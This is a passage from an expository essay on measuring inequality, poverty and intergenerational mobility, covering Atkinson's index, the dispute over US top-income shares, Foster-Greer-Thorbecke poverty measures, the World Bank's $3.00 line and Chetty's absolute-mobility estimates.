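| Equivalent income, ε = 1 | 29.9 | 28.2 | 34.6 |
| Atkinson's index, ε = 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Equivalent income, ε = 2 | 22.9 | 16.6 | 26.1 |
| Atkinson's index, ε = 2 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.48 |

Rival is the least unequal of the three by the Gini, and it is also less unequal than Early by Atkinson's index at ε = 0.25. At ε = 2, however, Rival is the most unequal of the three by Atkinson's index. The right ε depends on how much priority the worse-off deserve, which is an ethical question. Late is more unequal than Early at any positive ε, but its equivalent income is higher at both values of ε in the table because average income grew.

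Atkinson made a further, less obvious judgement when he required his index to stay the same if every income changes in the same proportion. If all incomes in Early doubled, the gap between the richest and the poorest would grow from 90 to 180, but the index would not change. Someone who measures inequality by how many dollars separate people will disagree with this requirement, and no proof can show that they are mistaken.

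I think a statistician could still use the Gini as Gini intended, as a plain description of how spread out incomes are. But a fall in the coefficient would then give us no reason to think that anything had improved. To judge that, we would still need to know whether its weights resemble our own.

### The dispute over American top incomes

Even people who agree on an index may disagree about which incomes to put into it. The best-known disagreement is over the income share of the richest 1% of Americans. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026) puts their share of income before taxes and means-tested benefits at 9% in 1979 and 18% in 2022. The poorest fifth's share fell from 5% to 4%, though average income grew in every fifth of the population. Taxes and benefits reduced inequality more in 2022 than in 1979, but inequality after taxes and benefits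 still rose.

Two teams have tried to divide all national income among the population, including income that never appears on a personal tax return. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman found a large rise in the share going to the top, while Gerald Auten of the US Treasury and David Splinter of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation found a much smaller one.

| Top 1% share of national income | Piketty and colleagues | Auten and Splinter |
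|---|---|---|
| Before tax, 2019 | 19.0% | 13.8% |
| Rise before tax, 1979–2019 | about 8 points | 4.4 points |
| Rise after tax, 1979–2019 | 6.6 points | 1.4 points |

The teams also disagree about the incomes of the poorer half. Piketty and his co-authors estimated that this group's average real income before tax hardly changed between 1979 and 2019. Auten and Splinter (2024), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, put the increase at more than a third before tax and two-thirds after tax. Brookings' *Measuring income inequality* reports that the top 1%'s share of after-tax income rose from 9% in 1960 to 15% in 2019 on one set of estimates, and from 8% to 9% on the other.

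Both teams accept that the income on tax returns has become much more concentrated. But that income was only 58% of national income in 2019. Researchers have to infer who received the rest from indirect evidence.

Auten and Splinter have good reasons not to take tax returns at face value. A 1986 tax reform cut the top personal rate from 50% to 28%, below the top corporate rate, and many business owners responded by moving profits from company accounts to their personal returns. Some of the apparent rise in inequality was therefore income that the rich already had. Marriage also declined much more among people with low and middle incomes than among the rich, which increased the number of separate returns, so "the top 1% of returns" came to include more people. Tax audits also found that many people who under-report business income report a loss, and the other team's original method had left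 these people out.

In *Income Inequality in the United States*, a comment on Auten and Splinter's article of the same name, Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026) trace three-quarters of the disagreement to eight assumptions. The assumption with the largest effect concerns partnerships, a form of business common in property, oil and law. Tax law lets a partnership write off buildings and machines faster than they wear out, so its taxable profit is smaller than its real profit. The difference was negligible in 1980 but reached 2.2% of national income in 2019. Piketty and his colleagues assign this hidden income to people who report partnership profits or losses, and 65% of it goes to the top 1%. Auten and Splinter assign it according to the write-offs on personal tax returns. Those write-offs come overwhelmingly from people who run a business alone, such as ride-share drivers, so only 11% of the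 hidden income goes to the top 1%.

The six assumptions that affect income before tax are as follows. "S-corporations" are private companies whose profits count as their owners' personal income.

| Type of income | Share of national income, 2019 | Part going to top 1%, Piketty and colleagues | Part going to top 1%, Auten and Splinter | Effect on the rise since 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnerships' excess write-offs | 2.2% | 65% | 11% | 1.1 points |
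| S-corporations' exempt income | 1.7% | 56% | 28% | 0.5 points |
| Consumption taxes | 6.6% | 19% | 7% | 0.5 points |
| Profits that other corporations retain | 3.1% | 33% | 28% | 0.4 points |
| Returns inside pension funds | 6.7% | 10% | 6% | 0.3 points |
| Tax evasion | 4.6% | 28% | 11% | 0.2 points |

Piketty and colleagues have the stronger argument on partnerships. The full chain of ownership is often impossible to trace, so they recalculated the top 1%'s share under several assumptions about who the hidden owners are and what reported losses mean. The results ranged from 55% to 72%, far above 11%. Their point about consumption taxes is also persuasive. Auten and Splinter add these taxes to consumers' pre-tax income, so a higher tariff oddly makes pre-tax incomes look more equal.

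The two remaining assumptions affect only income after tax, and the disagreement over them is mostly about definitions. Auten and Splinter treat half of what government spends on things like defence, roads and schools as income that everyone receives equally, about $4,500 a person in 2019. They also treat the government's deficit as a tax that falls mainly on the rich. The other team spreads both in proportion to income, so that neither affects inequality. The right choice depends on why we are measuring inequality. Public services affect how well poor people live, so it makes sense to count at least some of them when comparing living standards. If the worry is that rich people have too much political influence, counting them is a mistake, because people can't donate the value of public services to a candidate.

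The dispute is unresolved. In a reply to earlier criticism, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023), Auten and Splinter maintained that other plausible assumptions would change their results little. They do not seem to have published a reply to the August 2026 comment. Clarke and Kopczuk (2025), in *Measuring Income and Income Inequality*, did not take a side. They compared about a dozen published series and found that the top 1%'s share of income in recent years ranged from under 9% to almost 25%, depending on the definition of income, and they considered none of the definitions simply right.

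I would not go quite that far, because some ways of assigning income fit a given definition better than others. But an argument about justice should not depend on a contested number when a less disputed one is enough. The top 1%'s share of pre-tax income has risen since 1979 on both teams' estimates, but it is still uncertain whether its after-tax share has risen by much.

### Why wealth is a difficult symptom

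Wealth is always distributed much less equally than income. Wealth inequality is also harder to interpret than income inequality, largely because people accumulate wealth over a lifetime, yet it is often cited as proof that something has gone wrong.

Differences in age alone can make wealth unequal, even when nobody is better off than anybody else over a whole life. Suppose five people aged 25, 35, 45, 55 and 65 lead identical lives, each starting with nothing and saving 100 every ten years for retirement. On any given day their wealth is 0, 100, 200, 300 and 400, and the Gini is 0.40, the same as for incomes in Early.

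Debt can also make net wealth a misleading measure of hardship. A newly qualified doctor with large student loans has less net wealth than a homeless person who owes nothing, but few would trade places with the homeless person. Statistics on the poorest half by wealth therefore mix destitute people with some people who have excellent prospects.

Measured wealth also depends on how pensions are provided. Statisticians can count a worker's savings in a private pension fund, but a worker entitled to the same income from a state pension may appear to own nothing. People also have less reason to save for illness, unemployment and their children's education where the state pays for these things. Middle-income families then hold little wealth, while the rich, who save for other reasons, hold as much as before. A welfare state can therefore make life more secure for most people while raising measured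 wealth inequality.

Sweden, the usual example, has fairly equal incomes by international standards, but researchers often rank its wealth distribution among the more unequal in Europe. Precise comparisons are difficult, partly because Sweden abolished its wealth tax in 2007 and its statisticians then lost the records that had shown what each person owned. Generous pensions, free universities and sickness insurance explain some of the contrast, and some very large family fortunes also contribute to it.

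High wealth inequality is weak evidence of injustice, since it is common in countries with very different institutions. It becomes better evidence if we compare people of the same age and include their pension rights. We can also look at the very top, where life-cycle saving can't plausibly explain fortunes of a billion dollars, which are far larger than anyone needs for retirement.

According to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*, the richest 10% of the world's people own three-quarters of all wealth and the poorest half own 2%. Income is less concentrated, though the top 10% of earners still receive more than everyone else combined. The richest 0.001%, fewer than 60,000 people, held almost 4% of the world's wealth in 1995 and now hold over 6%, three times as much as the poorest half. Bloomberg's *World’s Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025)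 puts average wealth at almost €1 billion per person in that group and about €6,500 per person in the poorest half.

The wealth of the poorest half has grown since the 1990s, but the wealth of billionaires and people with more than 100 million has grown nearly twice as fast, at about 8% a year. Whether this is bad news depends on whether the gap matters when both groups are getting richer.

### Whether inequality is bad in itself

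In a 1991 lecture, the philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument against the view that inequality is bad in itself, called the *levelling-down objection*. If that view is true, removing an inequality must make things better in at least one respect, even if it is done by bringing the better-off down to everyone else's level. For example, if some people are blind and others can see, we could achieve equality by blinding the sighted. Most people think this would not be better in any respect, since it would help no one.

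In the five-household economy, a disaster that left every household in Late with an income of 12 would lower the Gini from 0.45 to 0. The poorest household would have the same income as before, and the others would have lost most of theirs.

The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts the conclusion that Parfit expected people to reject. He thinks universal blindness would be better in one respect but much worse overall, because equality is only one of the things that matter. In his view, the objection seems stronger than it is because it relies on the principle that one situation cannot be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone. Temkin uses two kinds of case to argue that this principle is false.

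In one case, from Parfit's own work, a society's policy uses up its resources and also affects who meets whom, and so which children are born. People living two centuries later have hard lives that are still worth living. The policy was not worse for them, since they would never have existed without it, but most of us believe that it led to a worse outcome. The other case, which concerns desert, is an afterlife in which the wicked do better than the good. Many people would think this unfair, and would see some improvement if the wicked did less well, even if the good gained nothing.

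The case of future people shows that the principle is false in general, but a defender can limit it to comparisons in which the same people exist either way. The limited principle still applies to the example of blindness. The case of the wicked counts against even the limited principle, but only for readers who believe that some people deserve to do badly. It gives other readers no reason to think that levelling down is good in any respect. Temkin shows that a person can value equality for its own sake without contradiction and without wanting to blind anybody, but I doubt he shows that anyone should value it that way.

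The objection applies only to the claim that inequality is unjust in itself. It does not affect someone who objects to inequality because of how it arose, what it causes, or what it is a symptom of. It also does not count against giving priority to the worse off, a view that gives more weight to gains for poor people without attaching value to the gap itself.

Parfit's objection affects how we should use the measures. The Gini and Atkinson's index are both zero, their best possible value, in the economy where everyone has 12. Equivalent income at ε = 1 falls from 34.6 to 12, because any loss to any household lowers it. People who find Parfit convincing can therefore keep using equivalent income, but they should check what happened to incomes before treating a fall in an inequality index as an improvement.

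### Extreme wealth as a separate indicator

Great fortunes may matter because they give their owners power, even when a society as a whole is fairly equal. In a country of a million people where one person owns 1% of all wealth and the rest own equal amounts, the Gini coefficient is about 0.01, close to perfect equality. But that one person has about 10,000 times the average wealth and might own the country's only newspaper.

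Burchardt, Vaughan and Robeyns (2026), in *The bottom line and the top line*, propose an indicator called an extreme wealth line, modelled on the poverty line. A poverty line marks the point at which living standards become unacceptably low, mainly because of the harm to the poor themselves. The extreme wealth line would mark the point at which a fortune gives its owner an unacceptable power to harm other people. These harms could be political, such as buying influence over parties and the media, or environmental, economic or social. Statisticians could then report how many people are above the line and how much wealth they hold above it in total. No country has an official line of this kind.

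The proposal treats extreme wealth as a cause of injustice, so it does not depend on inequality being bad in itself. The levelling-down objection does not apply to it, because reducing a harmful fortune would benefit the people it was harming.

The harm depends on what the owner does with the wealth, though, since one billionaire may buy television stations and another paintings. Burchardt and colleagues reply that the power is a problem even if the owner never uses it, because politicians may avoid taxing or regulating someone who could retaliate. This is a good answer about politics but a less convincing one about the environment, because the mere ability to buy a private jet produces no emissions.

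The same fortune is also more dangerous in some countries than in others, because strict limits on political donations and media ownership reduce the political influence it can buy. The paper suggests adjusting the measure of wealth for such rules, but no one has yet worked out how large the adjustments should be. It is also unclear where to set a threshold for harmful wealth. The evidence on how harm increases with wealth is patchy, and harm may rise gradually without any threshold. Poverty lines have a similar problem, but governments still find them useful.

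My main reservation is that Burchardt and her colleagues deliberately leave out the benefits of large fortunes. They compare their indicator to the violent crime rate, which also counts harm to others. But violent crime has almost no benefits, whereas some large fortunes come from products that millions of people wanted, and some pay for medical research. The researchers cite an estimate that rich people in Britain give away only 0.4% of their investable assets, which suggests that the benefits from philanthropy are small. That estimate doesn't cover what the investments themselves do for other people. A count of people above the line could usefully show that the power to do harm is growing, but to decide whether a country would be better off with fewer such fortunes, we would also have to estimate what it would lose.

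## Poverty

Poverty measures are unaffected by differences above the poverty line, so they give the same result whether the richest household in the five-household economy has 100 or 142. Anyone who uses such a measure has to decide where to put the line and how to add up the shortfalls of the people below it.

### From counting the poor to measuring how poor they are

If the poverty line is 21, the households with 10 and 20 are poor in Early, but only the household with 12 is poor in Late. The headcount ratio, which is the share of people who are poor, therefore falls from 40% to 20%.

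Now suppose that in Early the poorest household gives 2 to the next poorest, leaving them with 8 and 22. The headcount again falls to 20%, even though the only change is that the poorest household has lost a fifth of its income to one that had twice as much.

Sen (1976), in *Poverty*, set out to find a measure without such faults. He started from two axioms:

- *Monotonicity*: if a poor person's income falls and nothing else changes, poverty must rise.
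- *Transfer*: if a poor person gives income to someone richer, poverty must rise.

The headcount fails both. The *poverty gap* does better. It is the average shortfall across all households, as a fraction of the poverty line, with households above the line counted as zero. In Early the shortfalls are 11/21 and 1/21, so the gap is (11/21 + 1/21)/5 = 0.114. After the transfer the only shortfall is 13/21, and the gap rises to 0.124. In money, the shortfalls in Early add up to 12, which is what it would cost to bring every household up to the line if each dollar reached the right household and nobody changed their behaviour.

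The poverty gap satisfies monotonicity but not always the transfer axiom. If the poorest household gave away only 0.5, both households would stay below the line and their shortfalls would still add up to 12, so the gap would not change.

Sen's index combines the headcount (H), the average shortfall of the poor as a fraction of the line (I), and the Gini coefficient among the poor (G). Economists usually write it as H[I + (1 − I)G]. For Early, the index is 0.162, and it falls to 0.124 after the transfer of 2. Like the headcount, it therefore shows less poverty after the transfer. This violates Sen's own transfer axiom, which he later changed to exempt transfers that reduce the number of poor people.

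James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke found a simpler solution in the 1980s:

P = (1/n) Σ [(z − y)/z]^α

Here z is the poverty line, y is a poor household's income, n is the total number of households, and the sum covers only the poor ones. Foster, Greer and Thorbecke (2010) call α a "poverty aversion" parameter. At α = 0 every poor household counts as 1, and the formula gives the headcount. At α = 1 it gives the poverty gap. At α = 2 it squares each shortfall, so a household twice as far below the line counts four times as much.

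| Line of 21 | Early | Early after the transfer | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount (α = 0) | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Poverty gap (α = 1) | 0.114 | 0.124 | 0.086 |
| Squared gap (α = 2) | 0.055 | 0.077 | 0.037 |

*A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank handbook, compares α in the Foster-Greer-Thorbecke measures to the inequality aversion parameter in Atkinson's index, except that α concerns inequality among the poor alone. Under the Foster-Greer-Thorbecke measures, a country's figure is the average of its regions' figures, weighted by population. Sen's index lacks this property because it depends on how each poor person ranks among the other poor people.

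When α is above 1, these measures satisfy the transfer axiom even if someone crosses the line. Adler notes that economists disagree about whether they should in that case. Suppose a household with 24 gives 5 to a household with 10, leaving them with 19 and 15. The poverty gap and the squared gap both fall, but the number of poor households rises from one to two.

Despite these faults, the headcount remains by far the most popular measure. The World Bank's *Can we have a welfare index that is easy to understand* (2023) quotes the economist Harold Watts, who wrote in 1969 that the count "has little but its simplicity to recommend it". Simplicity is an advantage, though, since few people can picture a squared percentage. The World Bank researchers propose a measure that is easier to explain, the average factor by which incomes must be multiplied to reach the poverty line. A person whose income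 is half the line counts as 2, a person with a third of it counts as 3, and anyone above it counts as 1. With a line of 21, the average is 1.23 in Early, about 1.33 after the transfer and 1.15 in Late, so it ranks the three cases in the same order as the squared gap.

### Where to draw the line

The headcount halves between Early and Late only because the poverty line is 21. With a line of 19, one household is poor both times, and with a line of 25, two households are poor both times.

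Atkinson (1987), in *On the Measurement of Poverty*, argued that economists should make such judgements explicit, and he looked for comparisons that hold across a range of lines and measures. The comparison between Early and Late is one. The poorest household in Late has more than the poorest in Early, and at every other rank the household in Late has at least as much. Poverty is therefore no higher in Late at any fixed line, whichever Foster-Greer-Thorbecke measure we use, though the size of any fall depends on the line.

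A fixed line is *absolute*, meaning that it represents the same purchasing power at both dates. A *relative* line moves with the society's incomes. European statisticians usually put it at 60% of median income. The median household in the example has an income of 30 at both dates, so the relative line stays at 18, and one household in five is poor in both Early and Late.

Relative poverty can fall when the middle of the distribution gets poorer, because the poverty line falls with the median. Suppose that in Late the second and third households both fall to 19. The median is now 19 and the line is 11.4, which is below the poorest household's 12. Relative poverty has disappeared, although two households have lost income and nobody has gained any.

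A *societal* line combines a fixed amount with a share of the country's median. The World Bank introduced one in 2018, set at $1 a day plus half the median, with a minimum of $1.90, the extreme poverty line at the time. Because part of the line is fixed, it rises more slowly than incomes. With a fixed part of 4, for instance, the line in Early would be 19. If every income doubled, it would rise to 34, while the relative line would double from 18 to 36. Growth that raises all incomes by the same proportion therefore reduces societal poverty but leaves relative poverty unchanged.

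### Whether poverty is relative

These poverty lines reflect a disagreement about what poverty is. After the Second World War, British studies that used lines based on nutrition and other basic needs suggested that poverty had almost vanished. The sociologist Peter Townsend rejected this conclusion. In *Poverty in the United Kingdom* (1979), he argued that people are poor when they lack the resources to take part in the ordinary life of their society, including its customary diet, activities and living conditions.

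Sen replied in the early 1980s that poverty has an absolute core. In a famine that strikes everyone equally, everyone is poor even though nobody is worse off than their neighbours. Conversely, someone who can buy only one Cadillac a day is not poor just because others can buy two. Relative deprivation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for poverty.

He agreed with Townsend, however, that the amount of money people need depends on where they live. Sen's explanation was that poverty is a lack of *capabilities*, the things a person is able to do or be. One of these is the ability to appear in public without shame. Adam Smith had observed that this required a linen shirt in eighteenth-century Britain, though the ancient Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. The capability is the same in both places, but the goods it requires are different. So poverty can be absolute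 in terms of capabilities and relative in terms of income. (The multidimensional poverty index, which counts deprivations in health, schooling and living standards, grew out of similar reasoning.)

Townsend objected that Sen's core was too close to bare subsistence and that even the need for food is partly social, since what people must eat depends on the work and roles their society gives them. This is a fair point about nutrition, but Sen could accept it, because a docker needs more calories than a clerk to achieve the same capability.

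Sen's account also implies that the poverty line should rise as a society grows richer, but only as far as ordinary life becomes more expensive. There is no reason to expect that rise to be proportional to the median. This favours something like the societal line, though the theory does not determine how large the fixed part should be.

### World poverty at $3.00 a day

The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3.00 a day, in 2021 prices and after adjusting for differences in the cost of living between countries. For a family of six, that is about $675 a month in 2026 prices. World Bank (2026) estimates that 824 million people, or 10.1% of the world's population, were below this line in 2024. The March estimate for the same year was 847 million, and most of the revision came from a new survey in South Asia.

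The share of people in extreme poverty was 43% in 1990. It has fallen since then, but the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) finds that it has not changed since 2019. The report puts the number of extremely poor people in 2026 at 811 million, more than half of them in nine countries. Unless growth per person speeds up, the bank expects more people to be extremely poor in 2030 than today.

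The line itself was $2.15 until June 2025, when the bank raised it and the number of poor people rose by 125 million overnight. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) shows that this increase was the net result of two larger changes:

| Data on incomes | Line | Extremely poor people in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Old | $2.15, in 2017 prices | about 690 million |
| New | $2.38, the same line in 2021 prices | about 540 million |
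| New | $3.00 | 817 million |

Better data, especially from India, showed that the world's poorest people could buy more than the World Bank had estimated. This alone would have cut the number of people counted as poor by about 150 million. Raising the poverty line in real terms then added almost 280 million.

The World Bank bases its international poverty line on the national poverty lines of low-income countries. The median of the 23 lines it could use was $3.04 a day, which it rounded to $3.00. Several of these countries had recently raised their lines after adopting better surveys, which recorded more of what households consume. Even the best-known absolute line is therefore partly relative, because it depends on what governments in poor countries consider poverty. Comparisons over time are reliable only if they use the same line for every year.

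About 80% of the world is poor by a poverty line of $30 a day, which is close to the national lines of many rich countries. Some researchers want the World Bank to report a line 10 or 15 times higher alongside its current one. The World Bank's *Why an extreme poverty line is still needed* objects that a $30 line would draw attention to countries such as Slovakia and Hungary, where the largest shares of people have incomes just below it.

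This is a good objection to a $30 headcount, but not to every measure with a $30 line. The squared gap would count a person living on $3 as 0.81 and a person living on $27 as 0.01, so a high line would still direct attention to the poorest if people looked at that measure. But newspapers would probably report the headcount.

The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* reports that global consumption has risen by 70% since 1990, while people in extreme poverty have seen little improvement. This is partly true by definition, because anyone whose consumption rises above $3.00 leaves the group. The poorest tenth of the world's population is a better group to follow, because it remains a tenth of the population however much incomes rise. In its defence of the $3.00 line, the World Bank reports that this group's incomes have grown by only 0.1% a year over the last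 decade, so the poorest are falling behind on this measure too.

### Two American poverty rates

The United States publishes an official poverty rate and a supplemental one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2025* (2026), the official rate fell from 10.7% in 2024 to 10.2% in 2025, the lowest since records began in 1959. The supplemental rate stayed at 13.1%.

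| Poverty rate, 2025 | Official | Supplemental |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10.2% | 13.1% |
| Under 18 | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| 18 to 64 | 9.2% | 12.3% |
| 65 and over | 9.8% | 15.4% |

The official US poverty line dates from the early 1960s. Mollie Orshansky of the Social Security Administration took the cost of a minimal diet and multiplied it by three, because a 1955 survey had found that families spent about a third of their income on food. The government has since adjusted the line only for prices. It was about $33,000 for a family of four in 2025 and is the same everywhere in the country. To decide who falls below it, the Census Bureau counts cash income before tax, which leaves out food assistance, housing subsidies and tax credits.

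The supplemental measure sets its poverty line at 83% of the median family's current spending on food, clothing, housing, utilities, telephone and internet, plus a fifth of that amount for other needs, adjusted for local housing costs. It counts more of what families receive than the official measure does, including tax credits and food assistance, and subtracts taxes, medical bills and work expenses. Medical bills are largest for old people, which helps explain why their supplemental poverty rate is so much higher than their official one. For children, the extra benefits and the extra costs cancel out.

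The two rates also moved differently in 2025, and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Official Poverty Measure and Anchored Supplemental Poverty Measure Show Poverty Rate Declined* traces this mainly to the supplemental poverty line, which follows past spending as well as prices. Real spending on basic needs had grown in the years before 2025. When the Census Bureau left that growth out of the line, supplemental poverty fell from 13.0% to 12.6%. So poor families' resources improved a little in 2025, but the supplemental line rose too. Anyone who thinks need depends on how other people live has some reason to prefer the standard supplemental rate, although it is odd for spending from several years earlier to determine whether poverty fell in 2025.

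Both rates depend on a survey in which people under-report what they receive. The survey's total for food assistance in 2025 was $42 billion, but government records show $96 billion. The supplemental rate counts this assistance, so it is probably too high.

### Whether having enough is all that matters

A poverty line has moral importance of its own if Harry Frankfurt is right that what matters is whether people have enough. In his supporting example, ten people each need five units of some resource to survive, but there are only 40 units. Everyone dies if they share the units equally, because each person gets only four, while giving five units each to eight people keeps those eight alive.

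This case is also a problem for Sen's transfer axiom. The squared gap is 0.04 if everyone gets an equal share and dies, and 0.20 if eight people are saved and two get nothing, so it ranks the worse outcome as better. The headcount ranks the two correctly. Counting the people below a line makes sense when the line marks a real threshold, such as the dose of a drug that cures a disease.

Income rarely works this way. A household with 20.9 lives much like one with 21.1, and giving a household the last 0.1 it needs to reach the line can hardly matter more than giving 5 to one that remains far below it. Townsend thought he had found a natural threshold, an income below which deprivation increased sharply. Critics doubted that his data showed one, and pointed out that some of his signs of deprivation, such as not eating a cooked breakfast, could be matters of taste. Frankfurt's standard was that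 people have enough when they are content, or could reasonably be content, with what they have. That requires far more than $3.00 a day and varies from person to person, and a statistical office cannot observe it.

Another objection is that caring only about the threshold ignores how burdens are shared among people above it. In Late, the poorest household needs 9 more to reach the line of 21. The government could take the 9 from the richest household, which would still have 133. Or it could take 1 from the second household and 8 from the third, leaving them with 21 and 22, and let the richest keep 142. Either tax leaves nobody below 21, so every poverty measure is zero. Someone who cares only about people reaching 21 must therefore be indifferent between the two taxes, though most people would think the second clearly unfair.

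A defender of sufficiency can reply that 21 is too low a threshold. Indifference is easier to accept among the very rich. The philosopher Roger Crisp asked whether we should give the merely rich any priority over the super-rich when handing out fine wine in Beverly Hills, and it is hard to see why we should. But almost everyone falls below a threshold that high, so we need a rule for choosing among them. That rule will probably give priority to the worst off, as egalitarians and followers of Rawls already recommend.

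The philosopher Paula Casal separates the claim that it is important for people to have enough from the claim that nothing else about distribution matters. The objections mostly weaken the second claim. We need only the first to take poverty statistics seriously, so we can do that while also caring about who pays the tax.

### Injustice or scarcity

Even if everyone should have enough, a country may have a high poverty rate only because its total income is too small. If a country's five households have incomes of 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14, and the poverty line is 21, all of them are poor. Bringing them all up to the line would require a total income of 105, but the country has only 50. No division of that income could end poverty, so the poverty rate of 100% is no evidence that the country divides its income unjustly.

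In Late, by contrast, the poorest household is 9 short of the line, and the other four have a combined 154 above it. A levy of about 6% on that surplus would close the gap. The real cost would be higher, because taxes and benefits change how much people work and some of the money would go to the wrong households. Under Rawls's difference principle, an economy is unjust if other workable institutions would do better for the worst-off, and the persistence of poverty that would cost so little to end is fairly strong evidence that they would. Even Hayek accepted a guaranteed minimum outside the market. Nozick did not, so for him this poverty would be a symptom of injustice only where the poor are likely to have unmet claims to redress for past injustice. Some economists treat poverty as more than a symptom and make freedom from it part of an index of unfairness.

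In 2009 the economist Martin Ravallion calculated the tax rates developing countries would need to end extreme poverty by taxing only residents who were not poor by American standards. In most countries where average consumption was below $2,000 a year, the rates were prohibitive, often 100% or more. In countries where average consumption was above $4,000, the rates averaged about 1%.

This test covers only how a country divides the income it has, and injustice may be the reason it has so little. Mahler (2026) reports in *Extreme Poverty* that over half of the world's poor live in countries where poverty is rising, often because of conflict and weak governance. If a ruler's war destroys the harvest, the country does have less to divide, but people caused that scarcity and could have avoided it.

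The result also depends on whose resources count. The world has far more than enough to bring everyone up to $3.00 a day. Rawls held that his difference principle applies within a society and that richer peoples owe poorer ones a more limited duty of assistance. The philosopher Thomas Pogge argues that rich countries contribute to poverty by recognising whoever seizes power in a country as entitled to sell its oil and borrow in its name, which rewards coups and leaves the population with the debts. If he is right, some of the poverty in countries with little to redistribute is evidence of injustice after all, and much of the responsibility lies abroad.

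## Mobility between generations

The measures so far describe one generation at a time. They show that the poorest household in Late has 12 and the richest has 142, but not which families those households came from. Many people would accept large differences in income if poor children had a good chance of becoming rich, but would object to much smaller differences if places at the top always passed from parent to child.

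### Four measures of mobility

Economists most often use the *intergenerational elasticity*, which is β in this equation:

ln(child's income) = α + β × ln(parents' income) + other influences

The logarithms make this a comparison of percentages. If β is 0.5 and one couple earns 10% more than another, the first couple's children will on average earn about 5% more than the second couple's. A higher elasticity means less mobility.

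The *rank-rank slope* compares the income ranks of parents and children instead of their incomes. Researchers rank children against others of their own generation and parents against other parents. If the slope is 0.3, children whose parents rank ten percentiles higher will rank three percentiles higher on average. Unlike this slope, the elasticity also depends on how spread out incomes are. It equals the correlation between the two generations' log incomes, multiplied by the spread of the children's log incomes and divided by the spread of the parents'. Rising inequality can therefore raise the elasticity even if no family changes rank.

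A *transition matrix* is a table with a row for each parental income group and a column for each income group the children could reach as adults. *Conditional Rank-Rank Regression via Deep Conditional Transformation Models* (2026) explains that with ten equal groups, every cell would be close to 10% if children's incomes were unrelated to their fathers'. With five groups, the benchmark is 20%. In *Equality via Mobility* (2015), the philosopher Govind Persad cites American wealth figures in which 36% of children from the poorest fifth stayed there as adults and only 7% reached the richest fifth. A matrix can show that families are stuck at the bottom or secure at the top, while a single slope gives only an average across all families.

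These three measures concern relative mobility, which is how weakly a child's place depends on the parents' place. *Absolute mobility* is the share of children who earn more than their parents did, after inflation. The two are only weakly correlated, according to research cited in *Nonparametric and Semiparametric Estimation of Upward Rank Mobility Curves* (Lai, Shih and Chen, 2025).

The five-household economy shows how they can come apart. Suppose the incomes in Early belong to five sets of parents, and those in Late to their grown-up children, one from each family. Two of the many possible family histories are these:

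| Family | Parents (Early) | Child (Late), ranks kept | Child (Late), top and bottom swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 142 |
| B | 20 | 22 | 22 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| D | 40 | 44 | 44 |
| E | 100 | 142 | 12 |
| Rank correlation | | 1 | −0.6 |
| Elasticity | | 1.07 | −0.89 |
| Children who out-earn their parents | | 80% | 60% |

If every family keeps its rank, there is no relative mobility, but four of the five children earn more than their parents. If the top and bottom families swap ranks, relative mobility rises and absolute mobility falls, because E's child now earns much less than E did. The parents' incomes and the children's incomes are distributed the same way in both cases, so the Gini coefficient, the poverty rate and equivalent income are also the same. All three measures obey anonymity, meaning that they don't depend on who has which income.

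A negative rank correlation is an odd form of mobility, since it means that high-ranking parents tend to have low-ranking children. But absolute mobility would be even lower if children's ranks were random. The rank correlation would then average zero, and on average only 56% of children would earn more than their parents.

### The fall in American absolute mobility

*The fading American dream* (Chetty, Grusky and colleagues, 2017) contains the best-known estimates of absolute mobility. It found that 92% of American children born in 1940 earned at least as much as their parents had, but only 50% of those born in 1984 did. The estimates compare family income before tax when each generation was about thirty.

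Hardly any records link people born in 1940 to their parents' incomes, so the researchers used censuses and surveys to find how incomes were distributed among parents and among children. They then used tax records on more than ten million pairs of parents and children, with the children born in the early 1980s, to find how often each parental income rank occurred with each child's rank. They assumed that this pattern of ranks had been the same since 1940.

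That is a large assumption, but it hardly matters for the early cohorts. Incomes grew so fast after 1940 that a child born that year to parents at the 80th percentile only had to reach the 14th percentile of their own generation to match their parents' income. Under every plausible pattern of ranks, between 84% and 98% of the 1940 cohort matched or out-earned their parents. A child born in 1980 to parents at the 80th percentile had to reach the 74th percentile, so the pattern of ranks matters a great deal for that cohort, but tax records show what it was.

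The fall was smallest among poor families:

| Parents' income percentile | Matched or out-earned parents, born 1940 | Matched or out-earned parents, born 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 94% | 70% |
| 50th | 93% | 45% |
| 90th | 88% | 33% |

The 50% figure depends on how researchers define income. *The American Dream Is Not a Coin Flip*, from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that it has overshadowed higher estimates in the same paper by Chetty and his colleagues. Families have become smaller, for instance, so the same income goes further. After adjusting for family size, counting taxes and benefits, and using a lower rate of inflation, Chetty and his colleagues found that absolute mobility fell from 96% to 72%. AEI is right that 72% is much better than a coin flip, but the share of children who fail to match their parents still rose from 4% to 28%, so mobility declined under this method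 too.

Two simulations of alternative histories for the 1980 cohort help explain the decline. With the faster economic growth of the mid-twentieth century but today's division of income, absolute mobility would have been 62%. With the slower growth that actually occurred but the 1940 cohort's division of income, it would have been 80%. Faster growth raises mobility less than a more equal division does because so much of the extra income goes to a small number of people with high incomes, most of whom already out-earn their parents.

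The main estimates assume that relative mobility stayed constant. The entire fall from 92% to 50% therefore comes from changes in how much income there was at each rank, not from children finding it harder to change rank. The fall does not show that American opportunities have become less equal.

### Life-cycle bias and the American elasticity

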